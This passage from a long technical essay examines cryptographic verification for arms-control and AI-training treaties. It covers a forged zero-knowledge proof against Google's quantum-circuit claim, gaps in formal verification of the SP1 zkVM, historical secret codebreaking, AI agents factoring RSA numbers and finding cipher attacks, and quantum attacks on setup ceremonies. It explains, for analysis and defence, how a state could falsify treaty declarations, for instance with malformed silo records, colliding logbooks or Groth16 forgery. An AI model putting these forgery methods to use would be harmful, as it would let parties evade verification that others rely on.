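| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Google's verification software accepted Trail of Bits' proof under the same verification key, even though the proof's figures were false. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the submitted circuit used about six million Toffoli gates and that no quantum computer could have run it.

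Two kinds of error made this possible. First, Google's program read the private input without checking that it was well formed, presumably because every extra check adds to the computation a proof requires. A malformed operation could therefore take effect in the simulation without being counted. Second, operations on a quantum computer have to be reversible, but the simulator accepted some that erased information, which made the circuit much easier to build.

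Neither SP1 nor Groth16 failed. The program had run on a private input and produced those figures, so even a flawless zkVM would have accepted the forgery. The zero in the last row would make any expert suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have claimed any number of Toffoli gates, and a forger who wanted to be believed would have chosen something like two million.

Google patched the program, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. The forgery meant that the original proof was no longer good evidence that the circuits existed, but it gave no reason to think they did not.

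A treaty proof has the same structure, and its private input comes from the party under suspicion. A program might read 1,000 silo records and add one to the total for each record that contains 1, meaning "full". If it doesn't check that every other record contains 0, a state can write 2 for a full silo and keep it out of the count. If it doesn't check that all the silo numbers differ, the state can list an empty silo twice and leave out a full one. In either case, the commitments open correctly and the proof is valid. The problem is larger in the AI training design, because its checker reads a whole specification written by the developer.

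### Small programs, second programs and audits

The best protection against accidental flaws is to keep the amount of code that needs checking small. A silo count needs only the range proofs described earlier, which take a few pages of code and no zkVM. Proofs about AI training cannot avoid a zkVM, but the treaty can require a short checking program and forbid switching off safety checks to reduce the computation.

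Each state can also write its own checking program. The state that receives a proof has the stronger motive to reject malformed data, so it could write the program, and the prover could review it for leaks. For important declarations, the prover could run two independently written programs on the same commitments and hand over both proofs. If one program accepts a malformed record, the other will probably reject it. Using two programs would roughly double the cost of proving, but by Peigné and colleagues' estimate the total would still be under 1% of an AI training budget.

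Writing two programs independently helps less when both teams follow the same flawed document. Every faithful implementation of BCTV14 published the dangerous elements. But if a programmer had left them out to save space, the resulting list would have been shorter than everyone else's, and comparing the lists might have led somebody to ask what the extra elements were for.

Publishing the code lets outsiders look for errors, and Trail of Bits says it could find these errors only because Google released its simulator and instructions. Publication also helps hostile readers, but a rival state will have the checking program anyway. Automated tools do not yet replace human reviewers. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on real flaws in circuits. At least one tool found the flaw in 32 of 70 cases when given the faulty code in isolation,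 but in only 11 of 56 when given the whole project. No tool detected any of the six flaws in the basic design of a circuit. The study did not measure how well AI models do at the same task, but the Orchard discovery suggests that they can find flaws that years of review have missed. Each party should run the strongest models available on the treaty's code before ratification and again whenever better models appear.

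### What machine-checked proofs covered in 2026

Testing and auditing can find errors but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification tries to show this by proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precise specification. The proof is usually written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

Succinct develops SP1, the zkVM that Google used. In October 2025 it announced in *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* that, with the company Nethermind, it had verified the equations for 62 machine instructions against the official specification of the RISC-V processor design. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) reviewed the Lean code and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them.

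The other 11 failed for several reasons. One theorem assumed, because of a copying error, that the same flag was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem although it established nothing. Four theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one. Several proofs were unfinished or missing. For a jump instruction, the theorem excluded by assumption a case that the RISC-V standard allows. SP1 handled that case wrongly, so an honest prover would crash. An ordinary test suite found that bug, and Succinct fixed it. Gunton reports no way to forge a proof using any of these gaps, and the instruction with the contradictory theorem had always worked correctly.

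The 51 good proofs are about single instructions. Succinct's announcement lists what they assume to be correct, including the mechanism that ties the separate parts of the machine together, the underlying proof system and the tool that copies the equations into Lean. Succinct had also not yet proved that a value read from memory is the one last written there. A missile-counting program would be useless if it could read back a different number from the one it had stored, even if it added correctly.

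Researchers had made even less progress on verifying the verifier itself. In their July 2026 survey, Kolozyan and colleagues list one such project. It worked from a hand-written model, so somebody must still show that the model matches the software inspectors would run. They describe the field's results as isolated. Verification matters because, as *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) notes, a single wrong multiplication or faulty Merkle check can silently invalidate every proof a zkVM makes.

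AI is making the work faster. The same paper describes using two AI systems to write Lean proofs about components of zkVMs. Lean checks whatever they write, so a state need not trust the AI or the company behind it. The other obstacle is that zkVM architectures keep changing, and the Ethereum Foundation expects verification to reach its full potential only once they have stabilised. Treaty parties could reduce this problem by choosing one version of one zkVM and changing it only to repair faults while their mathematicians complete the proofs.

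### Whether the specification is right

Even a complete set of proofs would show only that the software meets its specification. Kolozyan and colleagues treat the program that runs on the zkVM as a mostly separate problem, although Google's errors were in that program. Verification in Lean would have caught the simulator's missing rule about reversibility only if someone had included that rule in the specification.

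RISC-V instructions have an official specification that thousands of engineers use, but the parties to an arms treaty would have to write their own. Each side could separately translate the treaty text into Lean, then try to prove that both versions accept the same records. If the proof fails, one side has probably left out a rule, such as the one against listing a silo twice. Each side could also pay a team to invent false declarations that satisfy the specification.

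These measures can't catch something that neither side considered. If both specifications count silos when the treaty is meant to limit missiles, a state can keep its 501st missile on a truck, and all its proofs will be correct.

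## Secret advances in codebreaking

A state has made a secret advance in codebreaking when it can break a scheme that the public believes is secure. Two states can draw their parameters from a lottery, destroy every setup secret and verify each line of the checking program, and one of them may still know how to break the underlying mathematics. The weakness is part of the scheme itself and was not planted, so neither a setup ceremony nor an honestly chosen seed can remove it. Unlike a trapdoor, it doesn't depend on a secret number that its owner can protect, so anyone else who discovers the same method can use it too.

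### What agencies knew first

The American Data Encryption Standard (DES), published in draft in 1975, relies on eight small substitution tables that IBM designed in consultation with the NSA. Critics suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and counts how often each difference appears between the outputs. Some differences appear more often than chance would predict, and the excess reveals bits of the key. The method broke several other ciphers, but the tables made DES unusually resistant to it.

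In 1994, Don Coppersmith of the IBM team explained that they had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because publication would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. As a result, DES users were protected against an attack they had never heard of, but users of other ciphers were not.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a similar lead in making codes. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the RSA system that three American academics published in 1977. In 1974, Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. GCHQ admitted this only in 1997.

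A third case is the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA hash function that NIST published in 1993. Two years later, NIST issued a slightly altered version, SHA-1, to correct a flaw that the NSA had found but would not describe. In 1998, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked against the original but not against SHA-1.

| Advance | Known in secret | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
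| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| RSA-type encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Flaw in the first SHA | by 1995 | 1998 | about 3 years |

The table could mislead in either direction. Hardly anyone outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, so sixteen years is probably a poor guide to the gap today. But the table includes only gaps where outsiders rediscovered the secret and someone later confirmed it, so it omits any that are still open. Agencies also aren't ahead on everything. The DES tables have no special resistance to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, most likely because their designers didn't know about it.

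### Flame's unpublished collision

In May 2012 researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could pose as a Windows update because it carried a forged Microsoft signature. The lecture slides *Modeling the security of cryptography part 1 secret key* use Flame as an example of a scare story about cryptography that reported a real attack.

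The forgery relied on the old hash function MD5. The forgers prepared two certificates, one innocent and one dangerous, and added computed filler until both had the same hash. One of Microsoft's licensing services signed the innocent certificate, and the matching hash made the signature valid for the dangerous one too. Academics had published MD5 collisions in 2004 and chosen-prefix collisions, the more flexible kind used here, in 2007. But when Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, examined Flame's certificate, he found an unpublished variant. The Washington Post, citing Western officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

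Flame is weaker evidence of a secret break than people sometimes suggest, since everyone who followed the field already knew that MD5 was unsafe. It does show that some government employed people who could do original work on hash collisions, and that it used their work in an operation. A state with a collision attack on a treaty's hash function could write two logbooks for silo 317, one recording the silo as full and the other as empty, publish their common hash, and later reveal whichever suited it. It would have to prepare both before publishing the hash, because a collision attack wouldn't let it change a logbook it had already committed to honestly.

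### SIDH fails within a month

Public schemes can also be broken without warning. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a way for two parties to agree on a key that a quantum computer was not expected to find. Each party's secret was a route from one elliptic curve to another through a huge network of curves. To let the two routes meet, each party also published where its route sent certain points.

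On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, in its post-quantum competition for another round of study. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered the secret key from the extra points included in SIDH public keys. For the smallest proposed parameters, the attack took about an hour on a single processor core. It relied mainly on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, in a part of geometry that few cryptographers read about.

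SIDH had survived eleven years of public scrutiny, and its estimated security had not been falling. If Castryck and Decru had worked for an intelligence agency and kept their attack secret, nobody else would have had a technical reason to suspect it on 31 July. The case also shows the value of age and wide use, since SIKE was a young candidate that had never become a standard, and the older and widely used SHA-256 has not suffered a comparable break.

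### Google's circuits after two months

Google's decision to withhold its quantum circuits provides a rare measurement of how long others need to find a secret they know exists. Babbush and colleagues feared that publishing the circuits in detail would help attackers before owners could replace their vulnerable systems. They still published estimates of the computing resources the attack would need, because defenders who overestimated those resources might delay replacing their systems.

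In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson immediately doubted that the secret would last. The decision to keep it reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the result. Cryptographers he consulted rejected the comparison and said that decades of experience favoured publication. A reader of the post recalled that in 2017 someone had rebuilt a withheld attack on conventional cryptography within a week.

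This time, comparable circuits were made public in about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes open circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the interval at 63 days. By 26 July, more than a hundred people working with AI agents had produced much better circuits in a public contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates was less than half of Google's figure. The contest's benchmark task is slightly easier than the full attack, but a version adapted to the full attack still needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than Google's circuits.

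Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) and concluded that "we should just publish openly." Gidney gave three reasons why announcing a secret defeats it: the announcement draws people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and everyone learns whom to coerce for the details. Google's researchers had also given away the main idea four months before the announcement, when they published, for a different purpose, a better way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer. Schrottenloher read that paper.

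All three reasons depend on the announcement, and a codebreaking agency would not make one. Gidney found the improvement about a year before writing, so Google held it for roughly ten months before announcing it, and for two more afterwards, without anyone matching it. Part of those ten months was ordinary delay in writing up the result. Still, the episode suggests that a secret lasts longer when nobody knows it exists, and an agency that publishes no related papers might hold one longer still.

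*How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, warning that researchers may now withhold their best algorithms for moral or commercial reasons or under government pressure, and that a blackout in academic publications would be a "tell-tale sign". EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that Google's announcement mentioned engaging with the American government. There was no blackout by the summer. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), which had Chinese state funding, openly published another design for the same attack.

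### Codebreaking with AI agents

A state may also be ahead without any new mathematics. RSA encryption and signatures are secure only while nobody can factor a large public number into its two primes, and researchers publish factoring records to measure the danger. The record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

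A 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, according to the usual formula for the number field sieve. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The public record had not changed for six years, partly because few people wanted to do the tedious engineering, but an agency with a budget could pay people to do it. States should therefore treat a published record as a lower limit on what a rival can do.

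AI has also begun to find new attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic announced two discovered by its model Claude Mythos. One weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports a smaller drop for one of the proposed sizes, from a target of 128 bits to at most 108 and perhaps as few as 81. Larger keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

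The other attack was on a version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, points out that even against this weakened version, the attack needs $2^{105}$ pieces of data, which nobody will ever collect. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. That failure is mildly reassuring about ciphers and hash functions of this type, but it reflects only one model's work over one month.

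On 30 November Anthropic published a result that sounded more alarming. An internal version of Claude had found a quantum attack on two new American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on the difficulty of finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations and called it "galactic", meaning faster only in theory. Three companion papers supported the security of lattice schemes. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can make it practical. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat but warns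 against dismissing the result.

Anthropic had shared these findings privately with several cryptographers earlier in November, so for a time a few people knew something the public did not, though the gap was harmless. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how news of the review panel's existence fed rumours of a catastrophe, and Martin mentions false claims that someone had broken RSA. Even without a break, a government that wanted to leave a treaty could cite such a rumour and declare its rival's proofs worthless.

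*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) cites press reports that findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, had led the NSA to advise an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. These findings were still unpublished in early December. Some people call the coverage overblown, and outsiders cannot judge findings they haven't seen. If the reports are right, private companies can now be ahead of the public in codebreaking, and at least one government knows what they found.

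### What a faster 3-SAT algorithm can break

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption beneath much of complexity theory. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", each with three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition. The hypothesis was that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs about $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables in the worst case. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

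The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Such a running time for 3-SAT sounds fatal for cryptography, because an attacker can rewrite a codebreaking task as a 3-SAT problem. To find an AES key from a message and its encryption, the attacker assigns a variable to each bit of the key and each intermediate bit of the calculation, then writes conditions that force every step to be correct. Any assignment that satisfies all the conditions contains the key. An attacker can also write the search for a second opening of a hash commitment this way.

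The size of the numbers explains why real ciphers survive. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a smaller factor, as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Suppose the rewritten cipher has 10,000 variables and the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1. With logarithms to base 2, $\log n$ is about 13.3, its square root is 3.65 and $\log\log n$ is 3.73. The exponent is about 10,200, which is worse than the 10,000 for exhaustive search. With that constant, the formula starts to beat exhaustive search only above 65,536 variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above $10^{10000}$ variables.

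An attacker on AES-128 has to guess only the 128 key bits, since the other variables follow from them, so ordinary key search takes $2^{128}$ steps. To be useful, the new algorithm would have to shrink the exponent from 10,000 to below 128. Computational Complexity makes the same point about two classic problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman. The algorithm gives nothing new for either, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

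Cryptographers trust AES and SHA-256 because decades of direct attacks have failed, not because of the hypothesis, so its refutation leaves that evidence intact. Knodel makes a related point about the lattice result: a weaker hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme, and even a proof that P = NP (that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable) would matter only if the resulting method were efficient. The refutation does not rule out much faster algorithms for the specific equations inside a cipher.

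The episode is more useful as evidence of how secrets might arise and end. A company overturned a 27-year-old belief in a private computer run and could have kept the result secret. But another company reached the same result within days, and outside mathematicians posted simpler proofs in the same week. If several laboratories run similar models on the same famous problems, a state that finds a break this way should expect others to find it soon.

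### Would a state use a secret break to cheat?

Suppose a state does find one. The argument that it would then cheat on a treaty has four premises:

1. The state can break some scheme that the public considers secure.
2. The treaty relies on that scheme.
3. The state can use the break without revealing it.
4. Cheating gains it more than the break is worth for espionage.

History makes the first premise believable, but only for particular schemes at particular times. There is no known case of a mature, heavily studied hash function being broken in secret while public cryptanalysis was making no progress. The premise is more plausible for something like Poseidon or a new post-quantum scheme. AI makes it more plausible for every scheme, but also makes it less likely that the state would be the only one with the attack for long. A state that needs thirty years of exclusive access to cheat would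 have to expect that nobody else will use AI to find the attack in that time.

A state that can secretly break one of three candidate schemes can argue for that one during negotiations on grounds of speed or convenience, much as the United States once urged ISO to adopt Dual EC. The rival's best defense is to be suspicious of any strong preference the other side can't justify, and to combine schemes with different foundations. To be useful, the break must defeat the property that verification relies on. For example, a method for reading encrypted messages does not let a prover change a Merkle root.

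How well a state can hide its use of a break depends on the scheme it has broken. A false opening of a Pedersen commitment leaves no trace, but a hash collision can. Stevens recognised the unpublished collision method behind the Flame malware from the forged certificate alone, without the legitimate certificate it collided with, because the filler had a distinctive structure. An inspector could search an opened logbook for similar patterns, but a new type of attack might leave none that anyone recognises. If the logbook were checked with a zero-knowledge proof instead of being opened, the inspector would not see the filler.

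Physical evidence is more dangerous to a cheating state. If the state has given a valid proof that a field holds 500 missiles and a satellite photographs 501, its rival knows that something failed. The rival may still not suspect the mathematics, because a programming error would also explain the mismatch. Britain and its allies acted on broken Enigma messages throughout the Second World War, often sending a reconnaissance aircraft first so that the Germans would think the information came from the aircraft. The codebreaking did not become widely known until 1974.

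The usual objection to the fourth premise is that no agency would waste such a break on a treaty. A method that opens a rival's military and diplomatic traffic may be worth more than a few extra missiles, and the agency loses it once the rival changes its systems. This is a good reason for caution, but the premise as stated sets the bar too high. The state doesn't give up the break by using it; it only risks exposure. It gains from cheating if

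$$G > pV + qD,$$

where $G$ is the benefit of the violation, $V$ the espionage value of the break, $p$ the chance that cheating exposes it, $D$ the damage from being caught in a violation, and $q$ the chance of that. Take $V = 100$ and $D = 50$ in arbitrary units, with $p = 2\%$ and $q = 20\%$. The expected cost is $2 + 10 = 12$, and most of it comes from the ordinary risk that somebody discovers the missiles or the data centre. With these numbers, better satellites and protection for whistleblowers would deter the cheat more than anything that made the break itself easier to notice.

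The parties should prefer cryptography that also protects secrets they care about, because a state that used a secret break to cheat on the treaty would risk exposing the break. A state that can break SHA-256 can forge software updates around the world, and it could lose that ability if the break were exposed. Few military or diplomatic networks use Poseidon, so a break there has almost no espionage value, and a state would give up little by using it to cheat. This consideration weakens as the benefit of cheating grows. A government that expected a hidden AI training run to give it a decisive lead might accept the loss of any intelligence source.

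A cautious agency could instead keep its own declarations honest and use the break to read the other side's. If the secrecy of the treaty's encryption or commitments depends on the problem the agency has broken, the agency can learn which silos are full from records the rival has already handed over. It sends no false proof and builds no forbidden missile, so inspectors have nothing to find. A cautious state is therefore more likely to use a secret break to spy on the treaty's data than to cheat.

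## Quantum computers and the life of a setup

The American mathematician Peter Shor published a method for computing discrete logarithms with a quantum computer in 1994. As far as the public knows, no state yet has a machine large and reliable enough to use it on numbers of cryptographic size. Whoever builds one can recover the secret that a setup ceremony was supposed to destroy.

### What Shor's algorithm breaks

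Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how soon a sequence of powers repeats. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example modulo 77. The powers of 18 first return to 1 at the thirtieth step. The fifteenth power is 43, so $43^2$ also leaves remainder 1, and 77 must divide $43^2 - 1 = 42 \cdot 44$. Since 77 divides neither 42 nor 44, it shares the prime factor 7 with 42 and 11 with 44. The method fails if the sequence repeats after an odd number of steps, as the powers of 15 do, but a random starting number works at least half the time.

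Finding the 30 is the hard part, and an ordinary computer has no fast way to do it for a 600-digit number. A quantum computer can hold all the exponents at once in a superposition and compute all the powers in one pass. It can't read them all out, but an operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes the repetition measurable.

The same idea works for discrete logarithms. In the toy ceremony, three delegations produced the string (2, 3, 6) modulo 23, with hidden point $\tau = 8$. The attacker computes $2^a \cdot 3^b$ for all pairs $(a, b)$ at once. Since $3 = 2^8$, raising $b$ by 1 and lowering $a$ by 8 leaves the result unchanged. In this small case, the Fourier transform and a measurement return a random pair $(c, d)$ with $d = 8c$ modulo 11. If the pair is (3, 2), the attacker divides 2 by 3 modulo 11 and gets $\tau = 8$.

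On a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm breaks RSA, the ElGamal and Digital Signature Standard signatures on sensor data, and every scheme whose trapdoor is a discrete logarithm. Deriving Pedersen's $g$ and $h$ from a hash does not prevent this, because the algorithm can find the $t$ with $h = g^t$ that nobody knew at the start, and it breaks Bulletproofs in the same way.

### What Grover's algorithm does to hashes

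Hash functions have no repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps. Finding an input with a given SHA-256 output would take about $2^{128}$ steps instead of $2^{256}$. At one hash per microsecond, a speed that Babbush and colleagues call fantastical, the search would take about $10^{25}$ years. A million machines searching in parallel would finish only a thousand times sooner.

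To break the binding of a Merkle root, a prover needs two inputs with the same hash. In theory a quantum computer could find such a pair in about $2^{85}$ steps, but the known method also needs a quantum-readable memory with about $2^{85}$ entries.

Privately retrying a Fiat–Shamir proof is an easier attack. If the soundness error is $2^{-80}$, Grover's algorithm needs about $2^{40}$ steps. If each hash takes 10,000 sequential gates at ten microseconds per gate, the search takes roughly 3,000 years, compared with 14 days on the ordinary chips considered earlier. A prover cheating this way would do better to buy ordinary chips. Merkle roots and STARKs with adequate security margins should therefore remain secure.

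### One computation, then forgery for ever

Babbush and colleagues sort quantum attacks on blockchains by how much time the attacker has. An on-spend attack must find a secret key in the minutes before the network records a payment. An at-rest attack targets a key whose public half the owner published long ago, so the attacker can take days or months. An on-setup attack targets the fixed public parameters. The attacker needs a quantum computer only once, and can then use the result on an ordinary computer for as long as anyone uses those parameters.

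An attacker with a quantum computer can break a powers-of-tau string by computing the discrete logarithm of its second element to the base of the first. The result is $\tau$, a number of about 77 digits. Anyone who has $\tau$ can use a laptop to open any commitment under that string to any value. The attacker could give $\tau$ to an ally or sell it, and the recipient would not need a quantum computer.

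Groth16 also falls to a single computation. Its verifier checks that $ab = \alpha\beta + \gamma s + \delta c$. A forger can copy the published elements containing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and use them for $a$ and $b$. The two products cancel, which leaves

$$c = -\frac{\gamma s}{\delta}.$$

Since ceremonies usually fix $\gamma$ at 1, the forger only has to find $\delta$. A quantum computer would reveal $\delta$ for every Groth16 setup, making each as open to forgery as Veil Cash, whose $\delta$ was public.

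The number of participants in the ceremony doesn't affect a quantum attack. Ethereum's 141,416 contributions all went into one $\tau$, so finding it takes one discrete logarithm, as it would with two participants. Destroying the participants' computers doesn't help either, because the attacker works from the published string. A well-run ceremony can assure a state that nobody knew $\tau$ when it ended. That assurance is no longer enough once the first capable quantum computer starts work, and the parties may not learn when that happens.

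Updating the string forces the attacker to repeat the computation. If B generates the string for A's proofs, B could therefore issue a new string each time, as a stopgap, and set a deadline too short for A to extract $\tau$. A one-week deadline would work against a machine that needs a month, but not against the superconducting machine that Google's researchers have modelled. They estimate that it could do half the work in advance, because that half depends only on the fixed starting point, and finish about nine minutes after receiving the new string. To set the deadline, B would have to know which kind of machine A owned.

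### How large a machine the attack needs

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the physical qubit, which may be a superconducting circuit, an atom or an ion. Physical qubits make errors far too often for a long calculation, so designers combine many of them into one logical qubit and correct the errors as they occur. The number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates a calculation needs depends on the algorithm, while the number of physical qubits and the running time also depend on the hardware.

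Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The zero-knowledge proof that Trail of Bits later imitated concerns these figures. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, designed a trapped-ion version of the attack for IonQ. Pappalardo and colleagues produced a design for the French company Alice & Bob, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) presents a neutral-atom design from the start-up Oratomic. The running times for Oratomic come from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

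| Design | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, superconducting | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
| Oratomic, neutral atoms | 256-bit curve | About 10,000 | 3 years |
| Oratomic, faster version | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days |
| IonQ, trapped ions | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Alice & Bob, cat qubits | 256-bit curve | At most 29,588 | About 1 hour |
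| Alice & Bob, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The rows rest on different assumptions, so the machine with the fewest qubits isn't necessarily the easiest to build. Google assumes one error per thousand physical operations and connections only between neighbouring qubits, so its design is close to a larger version of its existing chips. The other designs use fewer qubits but need more capable hardware.

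Alice & Bob's cat qubits, for example, are superconducting circuits built to suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate of 22,593 assumes no bit flips during the computation, which in practice means a qubit would have to go about a hundred years between flips. With only about an hour between flips, the total would rise to about 45,000. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months, enough for a smaller test problem, is far longer than anything measured so far.

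IonQ's 25.7-day run has an estimated 63% chance of success, so the expected time to succeed is about 41 days. Quantum Computing Report gives 40.7% as the proven lower bound, which would raise the expected time to at most 63 days. A state that wants to forge treaty proofs for the next thirty years could wait that long, though a thief trying to intercept a Bitcoin payment could not.

Every company in the table builds the kind of hardware it modelled, so each has some reason to make its design look practical, but the direction of change does not depend on one company. Physics World reports that estimates for RSA-2048 fell from tens of millions of physical qubits several years ago to one million in 2025 and 100,000 by February 2026. The algorithms are still improving too. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) split the attack on a 256-bit curve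 into 102 shorter runs, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The total work grows almost ninefold, but each run must stay error-free for a much shorter time.

### The machines of late 2026

Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, and IBM's Nighthawk has 120. A Californian laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but Physics World notes that nobody has yet computed with it.

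Counts of logical qubits need careful reading because not all logical qubits are error-corrected. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation that used 70 error-corrected logical qubits. *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, but did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. Infleqtion reached 30 logical qubits with only 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code can detect errors but not correct them. A machine that must restart after every error cannot complete a computation of 90 million gates.

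Reliability is a bigger obstacle than the number of qubits. As Guang and colleagues explain, the error rate per logical qubit and gate has to stay well below one divided by the product of the number of qubits and the number of gates. For 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, that limit is about one in 100 billion. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, for Quantinuum's Helios processor. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large.

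Most estimates also assume that every qubit works. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, criticizes this assumption in Craig Gidney's estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take one million qubits. ("CRQC" stands for cryptographically relevant quantum computer.) Google's newer estimate for elliptic curves uses a similar layout, so the criticism probably applies there too.

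Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026), in *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components*, measured the effect of such defects on IBM's 120-qubit chip. The median error of its two-qubit gates was about 0.3%, but the worst connections failed up to 17% of the time. The team found no place on the chip where a small error-correcting code, using a five-by-five grid of data qubits, would avoid every defect. With the defects left in, the logical qubit failed in 4.49% of correction rounds. Rearranging the code to work around them reduced this to 1.62% in the most affected test.

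Defects add to the number of qubits a quantum computer needs, but engineers can work around them. They are less of a problem for neutral-atom and trapped-ion designs, because atoms of one kind are identical and have no manufacturing flaws. Those designs have other problems, especially slow operations.

### Larger curves give little extra time

The published figures are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses for signatures. It has no pairing, so KZG commitments and Groth16 need other curves, such as BN254 or BLS12-381. Babbush and colleagues have not made detailed estimates for these curves, but they expect breaking BN254 to take only moderately more resources.

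BLS12-381 stores coordinates of 381 bits, which makes some of the quantum registers 50% larger. Google's circuits use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, so a rough extrapolation gives 1,700 qubits for this curve. Babbush and colleagues expect the first capable machines to be able to attack it. BLS12-381 is still the better choice for a new ceremony, but it will not make the setup last much longer.

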